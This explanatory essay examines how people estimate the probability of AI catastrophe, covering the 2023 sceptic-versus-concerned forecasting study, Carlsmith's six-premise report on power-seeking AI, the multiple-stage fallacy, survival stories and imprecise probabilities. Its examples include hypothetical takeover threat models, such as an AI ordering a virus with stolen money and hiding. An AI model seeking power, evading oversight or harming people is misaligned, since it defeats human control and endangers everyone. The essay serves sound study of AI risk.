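A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart. The crux narrows the gap on average only because both think "no" is more likely, and a "no" would make Yael less worried. Allowing for the chance of each answer, they can expect this crux, the best near-term one in the study, to shrink the gap by roughly one percentage point, or about 5%.

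The changes in estimates are small for reasons besides stubbornness. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 0.1% likely cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A sceptic with a very low estimate must therefore expect most news to change it very little. The participants also considered only one crux at a time, and several surprises together might move them much further.

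Some popular topics turned out to be irrelevant. The median participant in each camp would not change their estimate if the American economy grew by at least 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before releasing them. On other questions, participants disagreed about which way the evidence pointed. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten participants would think catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four would not change their minds. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

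Each camp would change its estimate most if its own allies changed theirs. If three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, announced by 2030 that they had halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic would not move. But if the estimate of the tournament's median superforecaster rose to at least 5%, the median sceptic would go to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably not just following their friends, but expected people they trust to change their minds only because of important new evidence. Even so, neither camp had much trust in the other's judgement.

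### The differences underneath

The disagreement was not about whether powerful AI is coming. Both camps thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Here are the medians for that and several other questions:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of such work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
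| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes extinction or another severe harm before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| AI causes extinction or another severe harm in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two rows on severe harm count outcomes such as the loss of half the world's population or a collapse in people's well-being. Over a thousand years, the camps nearly agree that AI is dangerous. The sceptics expect the danger to take much longer to arrive, because they think important tasks will still need people, robots will lag behind software, and companies will adopt new systems slowly. Three of the 11 sceptics thought AI would never displace humans as the main force. Nobody can forecast well a thousand years ahead, so the similar totals may not mean much. Still, "sceptic"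 is a poor name for someone who thinks a disaster is 30% likely, and one of the sceptics described a 1% risk as high.

The sceptics mostly accepted the first premise of the short argument above and doubted the others. They thought that few of the countless goals an AI could have would require it to kill everyone. The concerned participants replied that almost any ambitious goal would give an AI a reason to take resources that people need.

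This stemmed from a disagreement about what sort of reasoning to trust. Both camps gave a 5% chance that by 2030 the alignment problem would have a theoretical solution that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. If that happened, the median concerned participant would cut their estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. The sceptics wanted to see AI systems do dangerous things, or fail to, before changing their estimates much. They also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned participants started from the example of the large mammals that died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents.

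The sceptics thought extinction was unlikely because many things would have to go wrong, and the concerned participants thought survival was unlikely because many things would have to go right. Both descriptions can sound reasonable, and the study didn't find a way to decide between them. When Rosenberg and colleagues published the work in a peer-reviewed journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), they changed "potential and pitfalls" in the subtitle to "limits".

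The participants learned that they agreed about the arrival of powerful AI but disagreed about its goals, its speed and the value of theory. Nobody could have worked this out from the probabilities of 0.1% and 25% alone, so it would be too harsh to call the project a failure. Perhaps nobody should have changed their mind very much, since eight weeks of talking produced little new evidence about AI.

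A more serious problem with the answers themselves is that the procedure relies on people knowing what would change their minds, and the concerned participants were often wrong about this. They considered what they would think if AI killed people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes, their median answer was a 37% chance of catastrophe. After about an hour, it was 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%, so the group had gone from treating the same event as a very bad sign to treating it as a mildly good one. Many concerned participants also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of new interest in AI policy.

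### Convincing stories

Psychologists have found several ways that thinking about reasons can make judgements worse. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but the typical estimate was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives the suspension a cause, and people find a story with a cause easier to believe.

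The same mistake may explain the higher figures for loss of control in the AI Impacts surveys, and a written argument can encourage it. Suppose someone who doubts premise 4 hears that an AI could order a virus from a laboratory, pay with stolen money, and hide until the virus had spread. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to happen exactly as told. Critics add that such stories tend to skip practical difficulties, such as how the AI would check that its virus worked. A defender can fairly answer that the story is only one of many possible attacks. But to support premise 4, they need a reason to think that at least one would succeed, and more detail about this one doesn't provide it.

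Optimistic stories are just as easy to embellish. For example, "An accident frightens the public, Congress passes a law, and the companies fix the problem" is also a conjunction of three events.

Philip Tetlock, who worked on the 2023 project, described a related effect in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts to work through detailed scenarios for the future of Canada, including some in which Quebec seceded. As they imagined how each outcome could happen, they raised its probability, and many failed to lower the others to compensate, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the experts most willing to consider different points of view, who usually forecast better than the rest.

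Someone who spends a month on routes to extinction could easily overestimate the risk in this way, so it makes sense to spend as long on routes to survival and then check that the probabilities add up to 100%. But the effect is not inevitable. The sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, much of it hearing how AI could cause a catastrophe, and their median estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

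### Analysing one's own reasons

In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Their ratings correlated with the tasters' rankings at 0.11 on average, compared with 0.55 for students who just tasted and rated. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons while choosing university courses were less likely to choose the courses that earlier students had rated highly. Wilson and Schooler argue that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, such as a jam's lumps, and then adjust their opinion to fit them, even if other things had mattered more to them.

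An AI researcher who has trained models for years may have a sound intuition that some safety method will fail, without being able to say why. If an interviewer insists on reasons, she may repeat ones she has read in essays and end up believing a less accurate prediction.

It is much less clear that the result applies to extinction. The students had tasted the jam, so they had a reliable reaction that analysis could distort. Nobody has experience of AI causing or nearly causing extinction, so nobody has been able to correct their gut feelings about it by seeing where they were wrong. An unexamined feeling is not obviously better than an explicit argument, though the argument may well be flawed. The experiments are therefore a reason to take experienced people's hunches about the systems they work with seriously, but they give little reason to trust anyone's hunch about extinction.

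### One-sided searches and clever advocates

People usually find it easier to think of arguments for what they already believe, and a whole field can have the same bias. Some critics say that nobody has looked for reasons to relax about AI as persistently as safety researchers have looked for reasons to worry. If they are right, the arguments will be one-sided as a group even if each is reasonable. One reply is that this matters less now that the field is older. Once people have found the main arguments on each side, further searching adds little, and a newcomer can weigh the arguments without counting who produced them. This reply is persuasive if opponents have tried hard to find the weak points in the case for AI risk. But many objections come from people who spent little time on the subject, so some good ones may still be missing.

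A one-sided search can also affect how people judge each step. Katja Grace of AI Impacts suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited. They conclude, for example, that if companies have some incentive to build AI systems that pursue goals, such systems will appear almost at once, or that a law is worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project. She admits that this may be unfair, but readers can check a particular argument for this fault.

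Skilled advocates can also convince outsiders of false claims. Suppose Rosa gives a claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a skilled advocate defend it. If such advocates convince her 90% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong, being convinced should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which raises her probability to about 14%. A specialist who also starts at 10%, and whom they convince 90% of the time when they are right but only 10% of the time when they are wrong, should multiply his odds by nine and go to 50%. Rosa can therefore reasonably admit that she has no answer to an argument and still hardly change her mind. This applies equally to clever arguments that AI is safe.

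The sceptics in the 2023 project took a similar view of long arguments in general. One said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" when the two meet, unless the theory has a solid basis in something like mathematics. When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, a concerned participant named the poor record of long chains of reasoning that use vague concepts such as "intelligence" and have no direct evidence.

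A long argument whose steps have been tested separately deserves more trust than a short one that nobody has tested. Mathematicians trust proofs with hundreds of steps because they can check every step and the terms keep their meaning throughout. In arguments about AI, people can test few of the steps, and a word like "goal" may change its meaning from one premise to the next. The sceptics' attitude is also risky, because evidence that would satisfy them might arrive only when it was too late to act.

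### Faults that others can find

Defenders of examining reasons reply that readers can at least see these faults, such as an ambiguity in premise 2, a story that skips the hard part, or an author who treats a weak incentive as overwhelming. If the author had only said "20%", the same mistakes might lie behind the number, but nobody could identify them.

In the 2023 project, a sceptic whom the organisers call James explained why the METR crux would not worry him much. He said that a system might only just pass the test, have the abilities in principle without ever using them, or show them without harming anyone, and that people would probably respond by improving their safeguards. These reasons, unlike his probability alone, let a concerned reader address his points one at a time and perhaps write a stricter test that James would find alarming.

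The reply has limits. Written reasoning doesn't reveal the arguments that nobody has thought of. People may also write down respectable reasons that are not their real ones, and refuting those would not change their belief. Even when someone points out a supposed fault, others may not agree that it is one. After participants had inspected each other's arguments for eight weeks, what one camp considered careful reasoning still seemed like speculation to the other. So publishing the reasoning makes correction possible but doesn't ensure that anyone will accept it.

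### When to take an expert's word

Most people rightly accept a radiologist's reading of an X-ray without examining her reasons. She has read thousands of scans and often learned later what was wrong with the patient. Other radiologists would usually agree with her, and a patient who tried to check her reasoning would do it badly. When experts get feedback on their judgments and mostly agree, it is more reasonable to defer to their conclusion than to assess their arguments, and deferring remains reasonable even if they explain themselves poorly.

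An expert's overall p(doom) meets neither condition. An outsider who defers must still choose which experts to defer to. She could choose by examining their reasons, which she had hoped to avoid, or by picking those who think as she does, which would only confirm her existing view.

She can do better by deferring to experts on one premise at a time. AI researchers have tested whether current training methods remove unwanted behaviour, so on that part of premise 3 she should generally believe them over her own impression. Premise 3 also depends on whether companies and governments will act on a warning, which a historian or a former regulator may know more about. Premise 4 depends partly on how hard it would be to kill everyone, which is a question for biologists and soldiers too. A machine learning expert who gives a single figure for the whole argument is therefore estimating several steps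 outside their own field.

The time available also matters. Someone choosing a career can spend months on the arguments. A minister with a week to decide probably cannot tell a sound argument about AI from a clever but unsound one, and would be unwise to follow whichever adviser spoke last and most persuasively. She would do better to ask several specialists who disagree, and to prefer measures that most of them support, each for their own reasons.

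Some people outside the field find the worried researchers' arguments fairly persuasive but lower their estimates because those researchers mostly talk to one another. This is sensible if the adjustment corrects a real bias, but it gives researchers a reason to exaggerate. If everyone halves their figures, a researcher who believes 20% can get her view across only by saying 40%. One person who defers in this way worries about that incentive, while another who follows the debate sees no sign that researchers respond to it. A listener who heard only the number could not tell whether she had exaggerated. He would have a better chance if he asked for her argument, because she would then have to defend premises strong enough to support 40%.

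## Giving each step of the argument its own probability

A list of premises shows where two people disagree, but not how much the disagreement matters. If they also give each premise a probability and multiply these together, they can see how much a change to one premise affects the probability of the conclusion. Forecasters call this decomposition. The best-known attempt to decompose the case for an AI catastrophe is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

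The report is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith asks whether such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and breaks the question into six premises. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

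| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
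| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Readers can see which doubts lower the overall figure. Carlsmith expects perfect alignment to be very difficult, but he is much less sure how hard it is to build a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually encounter, so he gives the third premise only 40%. He gives the fifth 40% because $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control.

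He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, such as one that begins when somebody builds a dangerous system out of curiosity. He also warns readers not to rely much on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. Dividing an argument into premises is useful for showing what changed between estimates, but his note gives no new figures for the premises. Changes to just two of them could have been enough. Raising the first from 65% to 90% and the third from 40% to 60%, with the others unchanged, would give 10.7%.

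### What the reviewers changed

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, to review a draft, and later commissioned reviews from superforecasters. One reviewer put the risk by 2070 above 77%, using three steps instead of six: an 85% chance that the systems become feasible, a 95% chance that aligning them is much harder than building misaligned ones, and a 95% chance that catastrophe follows.

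The superforecasters' overall figure was 1%. They differed most from the report on the last three premises, to which they gave 25%, 5% and 40% instead of 65%, 40% and 95%. Their 5% reflects a disagreement about events, since they thought people would very probably keep control even after a trillion dollars of damage. The disagreement over the last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, may instead be about values, because two people who imagine the same future can judge it differently.

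The superforecasters' figures also don't multiply to their stated total. Their last three answers alone give 25% × 5% × 40% = 0.5%, so the product would be below 1% even if the first three premises were certain. If the figures are group medians, this can happen even when each forecaster's answers are coherent, because someone who gives one premise a low probability may give another a high one. Multiplying a group's typical answers to each step is therefore not a reliable way to calculate its total.

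### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong, but the reasoning looks bad even without the outcome. A candidate who has survived months of scrutiny and then won the early primaries is stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chances at the later stages should be well above 50%. If his chances at the six stages were 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, his overall chance would be about 14%.

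Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages and giving each a modest-sounding probability. Carlsmith cites him and describes three ways in which it could affect the report's own figure:

- People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true, so they do not raise the later probabilities enough.
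- People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the total.
- The conclusion may be true even if some of the premises are false.

The second is easy to underestimate. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, six at 70% give 12%, and six at 50% give 1.6%. Someone who thinks each of the six steps is 90% likely but writes 70% out of modesty will report less than a quarter of the risk they believe in. Adding five harmless-looking premises at 95% each would cut any estimate by 23%.

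A conjunction is less likely than its parts, and people often forget this, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In a reply to a reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepts that there are questions about multiple-stage fallacies but does not think the answer is to stop breaking claims down. He says that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, defending a separate multi-stage estimate, says that each stage explicitly assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. The writer still sees the number of controversial steps in the case for doom as a reason for scepticism.

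So the fallacy is a reason to check a decomposition, but it does not show that any particular product is too low. One check is to repeat the exercise with fewer steps. Carlsmith did this with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. If the number of steps had lowered his original answer, the shorter version should have given a higher one. But he admits that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so a stronger test would use people who had seen only one version. He also rewrote the argument as a list of reasons why things might go well and gave matching probabilities, though this check has the same limitation.

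### Steps that share a cause

Suppose you think two scenarios are equally likely. In one, AI is hard to control and governments are careless, and each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance. In the other, AI is manageable and governments are alert, and each step has a 30% chance. Your average for each step is therefore 60%, and multiplying the six averages gives 4.7%.

The 4.7% is too low by a factor of almost six. The chance of all six steps is 53% in the dangerous world and 0.07% in the safe one, which average to 27%. The result is wrong even though each 60% was correct for a single step on its own.

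Each step that comes true is evidence about which world you are in. After the first step comes true, the dangerous world is 75% likely, and the second step has a 75% chance, not 60%. The third then has an 84% chance, and the last three have 88%, 89% and 90%. These multiply to 27%, the correct answer. Multiplication is valid however strongly the steps depend on one another, as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have come true. Few people asked six similar questions in a row would raise their answer from 60% to 90% without a reminder of why they should.

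Several of Carlsmith's premises could share a cause in this way. If alignment is harder than he expects, dangerous systems will more often look safe enough to deploy, more of them will do serious damage, and people will find it harder to regain control. Each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so he should have adjusted for this, but nobody can check whether he adjusted enough.

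Dependence can also work in the other direction. A disaster costing a trillion dollars might frighten governments into strict controls, and worse accidents might bring a stronger response. Suppose that in one world serious accidents have a 90% chance of happening and, if they happen, a 30% chance of growing into a total loss of control, while in another, equally likely world those chances are 30% and 90%. The chance of both is then 27%, but multiplying the two averages would give 36%. So a critic who says only that the premises are correlated has not shown that the estimate is too low.

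### Why the number of parts matters

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, predicts some of these effects. It holds that people judge the probability of an event as described, and that two descriptions of the same event may bring different possibilities to mind. Each description gains support from whatever the person thinks of in its favour. The judged probability of A as against B is A's support divided by the combined support for A and B.

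People usually judge an event to be more likely when its parts are named, because the names remind them of possibilities they had overlooked. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%.

Suppose Priya gives doom a support of 1 and survival a support of 3, so her p(doom) is 25%. A friend then mentions three ways to survive: AI progress stalls, governments ban dangerous systems, or researchers solve alignment. She gives each a support of 2, which raises survival's total to 6 and lowers her p(doom) to one in seven, or 14%. If the friend had instead divided doom into a takeover, an engineered plague and a permanent dictatorship, and this had doubled its support to 2, her p(doom) would have risen to 40%,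 even though she learned nothing about AI in either case.

A six-premise argument for catastrophe names six places where it can fail, so it probably raises estimates of survival more than estimates of doom. But the theory doesn't determine which of Priya's three answers is best. The friend's list may remind her of real possibilities that she was wrong to leave out. A sensible precaution is to divide both sides in similar detail, and to be suspicious if the answer depends heavily on which side someone divided first.

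### Stories in which humanity survives

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the other end. They ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and describe four kinds of "survival story":

- In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so.
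- In alignment, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- In oversight, people can reliably detect and disable systems that do have such goals.

Doom requires all four survival stories to fail. Its probability can therefore be estimated by multiplying the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each chance is 50%, doom is 6% likely. If each is 90%, it is 66% likely. In a published reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung praises this approach for showing that neither side can treat its view as the default. Optimists also face a difficult task if they have to say which story will save us and why, though many people assume that the pessimist has to prove every step.

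The reversal changes less mathematically than it seems to, because both methods multiply the probabilities of a series of conditions for doom. The failure of a technical plateau, for example, is much the same as the first premise in the 2021 report. But the methods err in opposite directions when a possibility is left out. If the list of survival stories is incomplete, some futures in which people survive are counted as doom, and the estimate is too high. The estimate is too low if an argument for catastrophe leaves out other routes to it. Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk and the traditional method a lower bound, and recommends using both.

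Dung's example of a neglected story is a world with many superhumanly capable AI systems that people don't control and whose goals conflict with ours. None of them can take over because the others would stop it, much as no single human has been able to destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count such worlds as oversight. Dung thinks this strains the word, since no person is overseeing anything, but says the label matters less than whether people had such worlds in mind when they estimated the chance that oversight fails. Adding a fifth story called "anything else" doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of a category without some idea of what is in it. According to support theory, people will also give a vague remainder too little weight.

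The two bounds hold only if the probabilities of the steps are right. If someone puts the chance that alignment fails at 30% when it ought to be 80%, their "upper bound" may be far below the real risk, however complete their list of stories is. Dung suggests a useful test. If a person's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of the two is wrong. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the bounds are right, since someone who wants to appear consistent can easily adjust the probabilities of a few steps until the bounds fit.

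Some reviewers of the 2021 report wanted to reverse the argument more radically, so that survival is the conclusion that needs many things to go right. Suppose survival requires that researchers solve alignment, that every careless developer hold back until they do, and that the solution keep working as systems improve. If each of these is 70% likely, survival is only 34% likely. Another reviewer complained that the report should estimate the chance that people reach a state in which catastrophe has become very unlikely, rather than the chance that they avoid catastrophe by a certain date, since the world could reach 2070 unharmed and be in greater danger than ever.

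Whether this framing is better depends on facts about AI, not on logic. Survival requires every safeguard to hold if a single failure is fatal, but catastrophe requires a long series of failures if people can usually recover from them. The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were divided between these two views, and assigning probabilities to a list of safeguards or a list of failures would not have settled which list to use.

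### A risk that is probably below the average

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI. It put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI was built, and said a convincing case for 3% would greatly change its plans. One entrant with a background in health economics argued that the best estimate was about 1.6%.

He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree, and asked for a probability for each step of an argument based on the six premises. The average answers were not unusual and implied a risk well above 10%. He then treated each step as uncertain, repeatedly drawing a value for each step and multiplying those values together, instead of multiplying the averages. Most of the results were low, because one small value is enough to make a product small. He concluded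 that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

In a simplified version, each of six steps has either a 90% or a 30% chance of holding, decided by a separate coin toss. There are 64 equally likely combinations, and in 42 of them the chance that all six steps hold is below 3%. The geometric mean of the odds, the kind of average behind the essay's headline figure, gives 2.0%. The ordinary mean is 4.7%, and more than a sixth of it comes from the one combination in which every step has a 90% chance and the risk is 53%.

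So we are probably in a low-risk world, and the overall chance of catastrophe is still 4.7%. Somebody deciding how much to pay for protection needs the 4.7% figure. The geometric mean can be reasonable for pooling several people's answers, but it is the wrong way for one person to summarise uncertainty about which case is real. The essay's 1.6% is therefore too low for that purpose, even if all its inputs are correct.

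The essay's result also depends on how the steps are related, and the entrant acknowledged that it holds only under quite specific assumptions. If one coin flip decides all six steps, instead of a separate flip for each, half of the cases have a risk of 53% and the mean is 27%. A further problem with his data is that a respondent who says 20% and another who says 80% may disagree, or may have read the question differently, and it is doubtful whether each answer describes a possible world.

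His practical advice is better than his headline claim. If some worlds are far more dangerous than others, spending money to find out which kind we are in may do more good than another estimate of the average. The survey results suggest studying whether people could correct a misbehaving AI. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers on most steps, but non-experts put the chance that people could correct such an AI at about one in two, while experts put it at one in four. That difference accounted for nearly all of the gap between the two groups' totals.

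### One estimate and its revisions

In *My p(doom) is 17.42. Here's why*, Liam Robins, a mathematics student when he made his first estimate in 2025, assigns probabilities to the claims in Liron Shapira's Doom Train. He negates each claim to get the chance of staying on the train, then multiplies these chances together.

| Step | Late June 2025 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI arrives by 2040 | 85% | 95% |
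| AI can go far beyond human intelligence | 99% | 99% |
| It can be a physical threat | 99% | 99% |
| Intelligence does not make it morally good | 70% | 85% |
| It tries to take over | 75% | 75% |
| Attempts to align it fail | 80% | 80% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 80% | 70% |
| It does not spare us | 99% | 99% |
| Product | 27.7% | 32.9% |
| Robins's total from his own model | 37.5% | 42.2% |

The totals are higher than the products because Robins adds a second route. Even if powerful AI is not hostile, or people succeed in aligning it, he sees a 20% chance that things go badly, for example because its owners misuse it. This route adds between nine and ten percentage points to each year's total, which multiplication alone would have left out.

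He did not believe his own total, and in 2025 he cut it by 91%. He multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried.

This explains why his 2025 estimate appears as 2.76%, 3.38% and 8%. In the first version, published on 12 June, he gave AI a 50% chance of trying to take over, so his model's total was 30.6%, which the three factors reduced to 2.76%. He then read research by Anthropic on misaligned behaviour in AI models and raised the 50% to 75%. This increased the total to 37.5%, which the same factors reduced to 3.38%. The 8% comes from a debate recorded by Shapira, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, in which Robins changed the factors themselves.

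Robins called them Bayes factors but multiplied a probability by them, when Bayes factors multiply odds. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 3 to 5, and multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives a probability of about 5.1%, around 50% higher than he reported. Shapira found a more fundamental problem with the first factor. People will always observe that humanity has never gone extinct, even if it is about to, so the observation cannot favour safety as simply as Robins supposed. Shapira also warned that the factors are not independent of each other, nor are the stops on the train, and guessed that a good model would need 11,000 stops instead of 11.

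When Shapira asked Robins to set the calculation aside and give his intuitive estimate, Robins said 3%. He thinks this is because the factors describe what his intuition was already responding to. But his estimate before he began was between 1% and 5%, so he may have chosen factors that led back to a number he found comfortable. The multiplication doesn't show which explanation is right.

By August 2026 he had dropped two of the factors and given the superforecasters a weight of 60%. Their median forecast was a 0.88% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is not quite the event he was estimating. Adding 60% of 0.88% to 40% of 42.22% gives 17.42%.

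He calls the 60% largely arbitrary and says he could have combined the figures on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%. Applying the three factors he used in 2025 to his new total of 42.2% would have given 3.8%, so his revisions to the Doom Train's steps account for only about 0.4 percentage points of the increase from 3.38%. The other 13.6 come from the way he adjusted the result. Arguments about the superforecasters would therefore be more likely to change his mind than arguments about the train.

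## Stating how much is not known

Liam Robins's estimate of 17.42% doesn't show how much evidence he had for it. A forecaster could keep the number and say how much evidence supports it. A more radical option is to replace it with a range, or with separate figures for how strongly the evidence points to catastrophe, how strongly it points away from it, and how much it leaves open.

### The weight of the evidence

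In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of evidence from its weight. The balance is how strongly the evidence favours one answer over another, and the weight is how much relevant evidence there is. A new finding may raise or lower the probability of a claim, but it always adds weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that evidence can be balanced because there is too little of it or because different pieces conflict.

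A credence is resilient if new information would change it only slightly. Nadia and Felix, two engineers, both think a pump has a 10% chance of failing on its next start. Nadia has records of 100 failures in 1,000 starts, while Felix has records of one failure in ten. They start the pump and it fails. If each uses the recorded share of failures as an estimate, Nadia's rises to 10.1% and Felix's to 18%.

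Nobody can count AI catastrophes in this way, but estimates of their probability can also be more or less resilient. Karin puts the risk at 10% and expects experiments over the next year to show whether training can remove hidden goals from AI systems. She sees a one-in-six chance of bad results, which would raise her estimate to 50%, and a five-in-six chance of good ones, which would lower it to 2%. Weighted by their chances, these average 10%, her current estimate, because if she expected her estimate to rise on average, she should have raised it already. Jonas also puts the risk at 10% but expects his estimate to be the same next year whatever happens. Karin and Jonas would have equal reason to object if a company had to decide today, once and for all, whether to release a system. If the company could wait a year, Karin would have a much better reason to ask for the delay.

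But an estimate can be resilient without much evidence behind it. Jonas's estimate may be steady because he has already seen a great deal of evidence, because he expects to learn nothing soon, or because he ignores what he learns. Any of these could explain why the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration hardly changed their estimates.

### Three kinds of confidence

Intelligence agencies often report a level of confidence as well as a probability. In 2002, American agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that this could have meant that the claim was 90% likely, or that it was only about 60% likely but most analysts agreed on it. They recommend replacing the single scale with three:

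- The reliability of the available evidence is how far an estimate depends on facts about the case instead of the analyst's starting assumptions.
- The range of reasonable opinion is how widely sensible people could differ.
- Responsiveness to new information is how much the analyst expects the estimate to change, given the time and money available for further study.

An expert can assign a high probability to a claim and still have low confidence in that judgement. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President Bush that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme. He added that he could say so only with low confidence, because he could not find the other parts of the programme. Bush decided not to attack. The reactor there was years away from producing material for a weapon, so there was time to learn more.

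The head of the CIA's bin Laden team thought it 95% likely that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, while the agency's deputy director thought it 60% likely. President Obama had asked for more information in autumn 2010. By the following spring, officials had no practical way left to get any, and the people in the compound might leave at any time, so he ordered the raid. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the only major part of the uncertainty that had changed was how much anyone could still expect to learn.

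They also tested whether officials would use all three kinds of information. At the National War College, 223 national security professionals read short scenarios, such as a raid to rescue hostages who were either 60% or 75% likely to be in a certain building. The probability and each kind of confidence affected their opinions, although the effect of reliable evidence on support for action narrowly missed statistical significance. Officials were most willing to wait when the analysts thought their estimate might change. Disagreement among the analysts mattered more when they expected no change. Average willingness to wait was then 5.0 on a seven-point scale if the analysts disagreed substantially and 4.3 if they mostly agreed. The officials responded sensibly to these distinctions without having been taught them, though the scenarios were hypothetical and put them under no pressure.

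The IPCC, the climate panel, similarly asks its authors to assess the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, separately from the likelihood of an outcome. A statement about AI in this style might be, "Extinction by 2100 is unlikely, but the evidence is limited and experts disagree widely." A minister would learn more from this than from "10%", but she still wouldn't know whether to wait, because she couldn't infer from the evidence or the level of agreement how soon the estimate might improve.

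### A range instead of a number

An imprecise probability represents a person's belief by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise credence and updates it by Bayes' rule, but the members never settle on a compromise. If their probabilities of doom run from 5% to 30%, the person's imprecise probability has that range.

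Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in 1961 that makes imprecise credences attractive. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No precise probabilities can justify both choices. The first makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if blue is more likely than red, since yellow wins both of those bets. An imprecise credence allows both choices. Red has a probability of exactly one third and blue has anything from zero to two thirds, so these people are choosing the bets whose chances they know.

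The philosopher James Joyce argues that when evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, the right response is to "refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". He thinks this applies even to a perfect reasoner, who would have no better grounds for choosing 10% over 11% given the same evidence.

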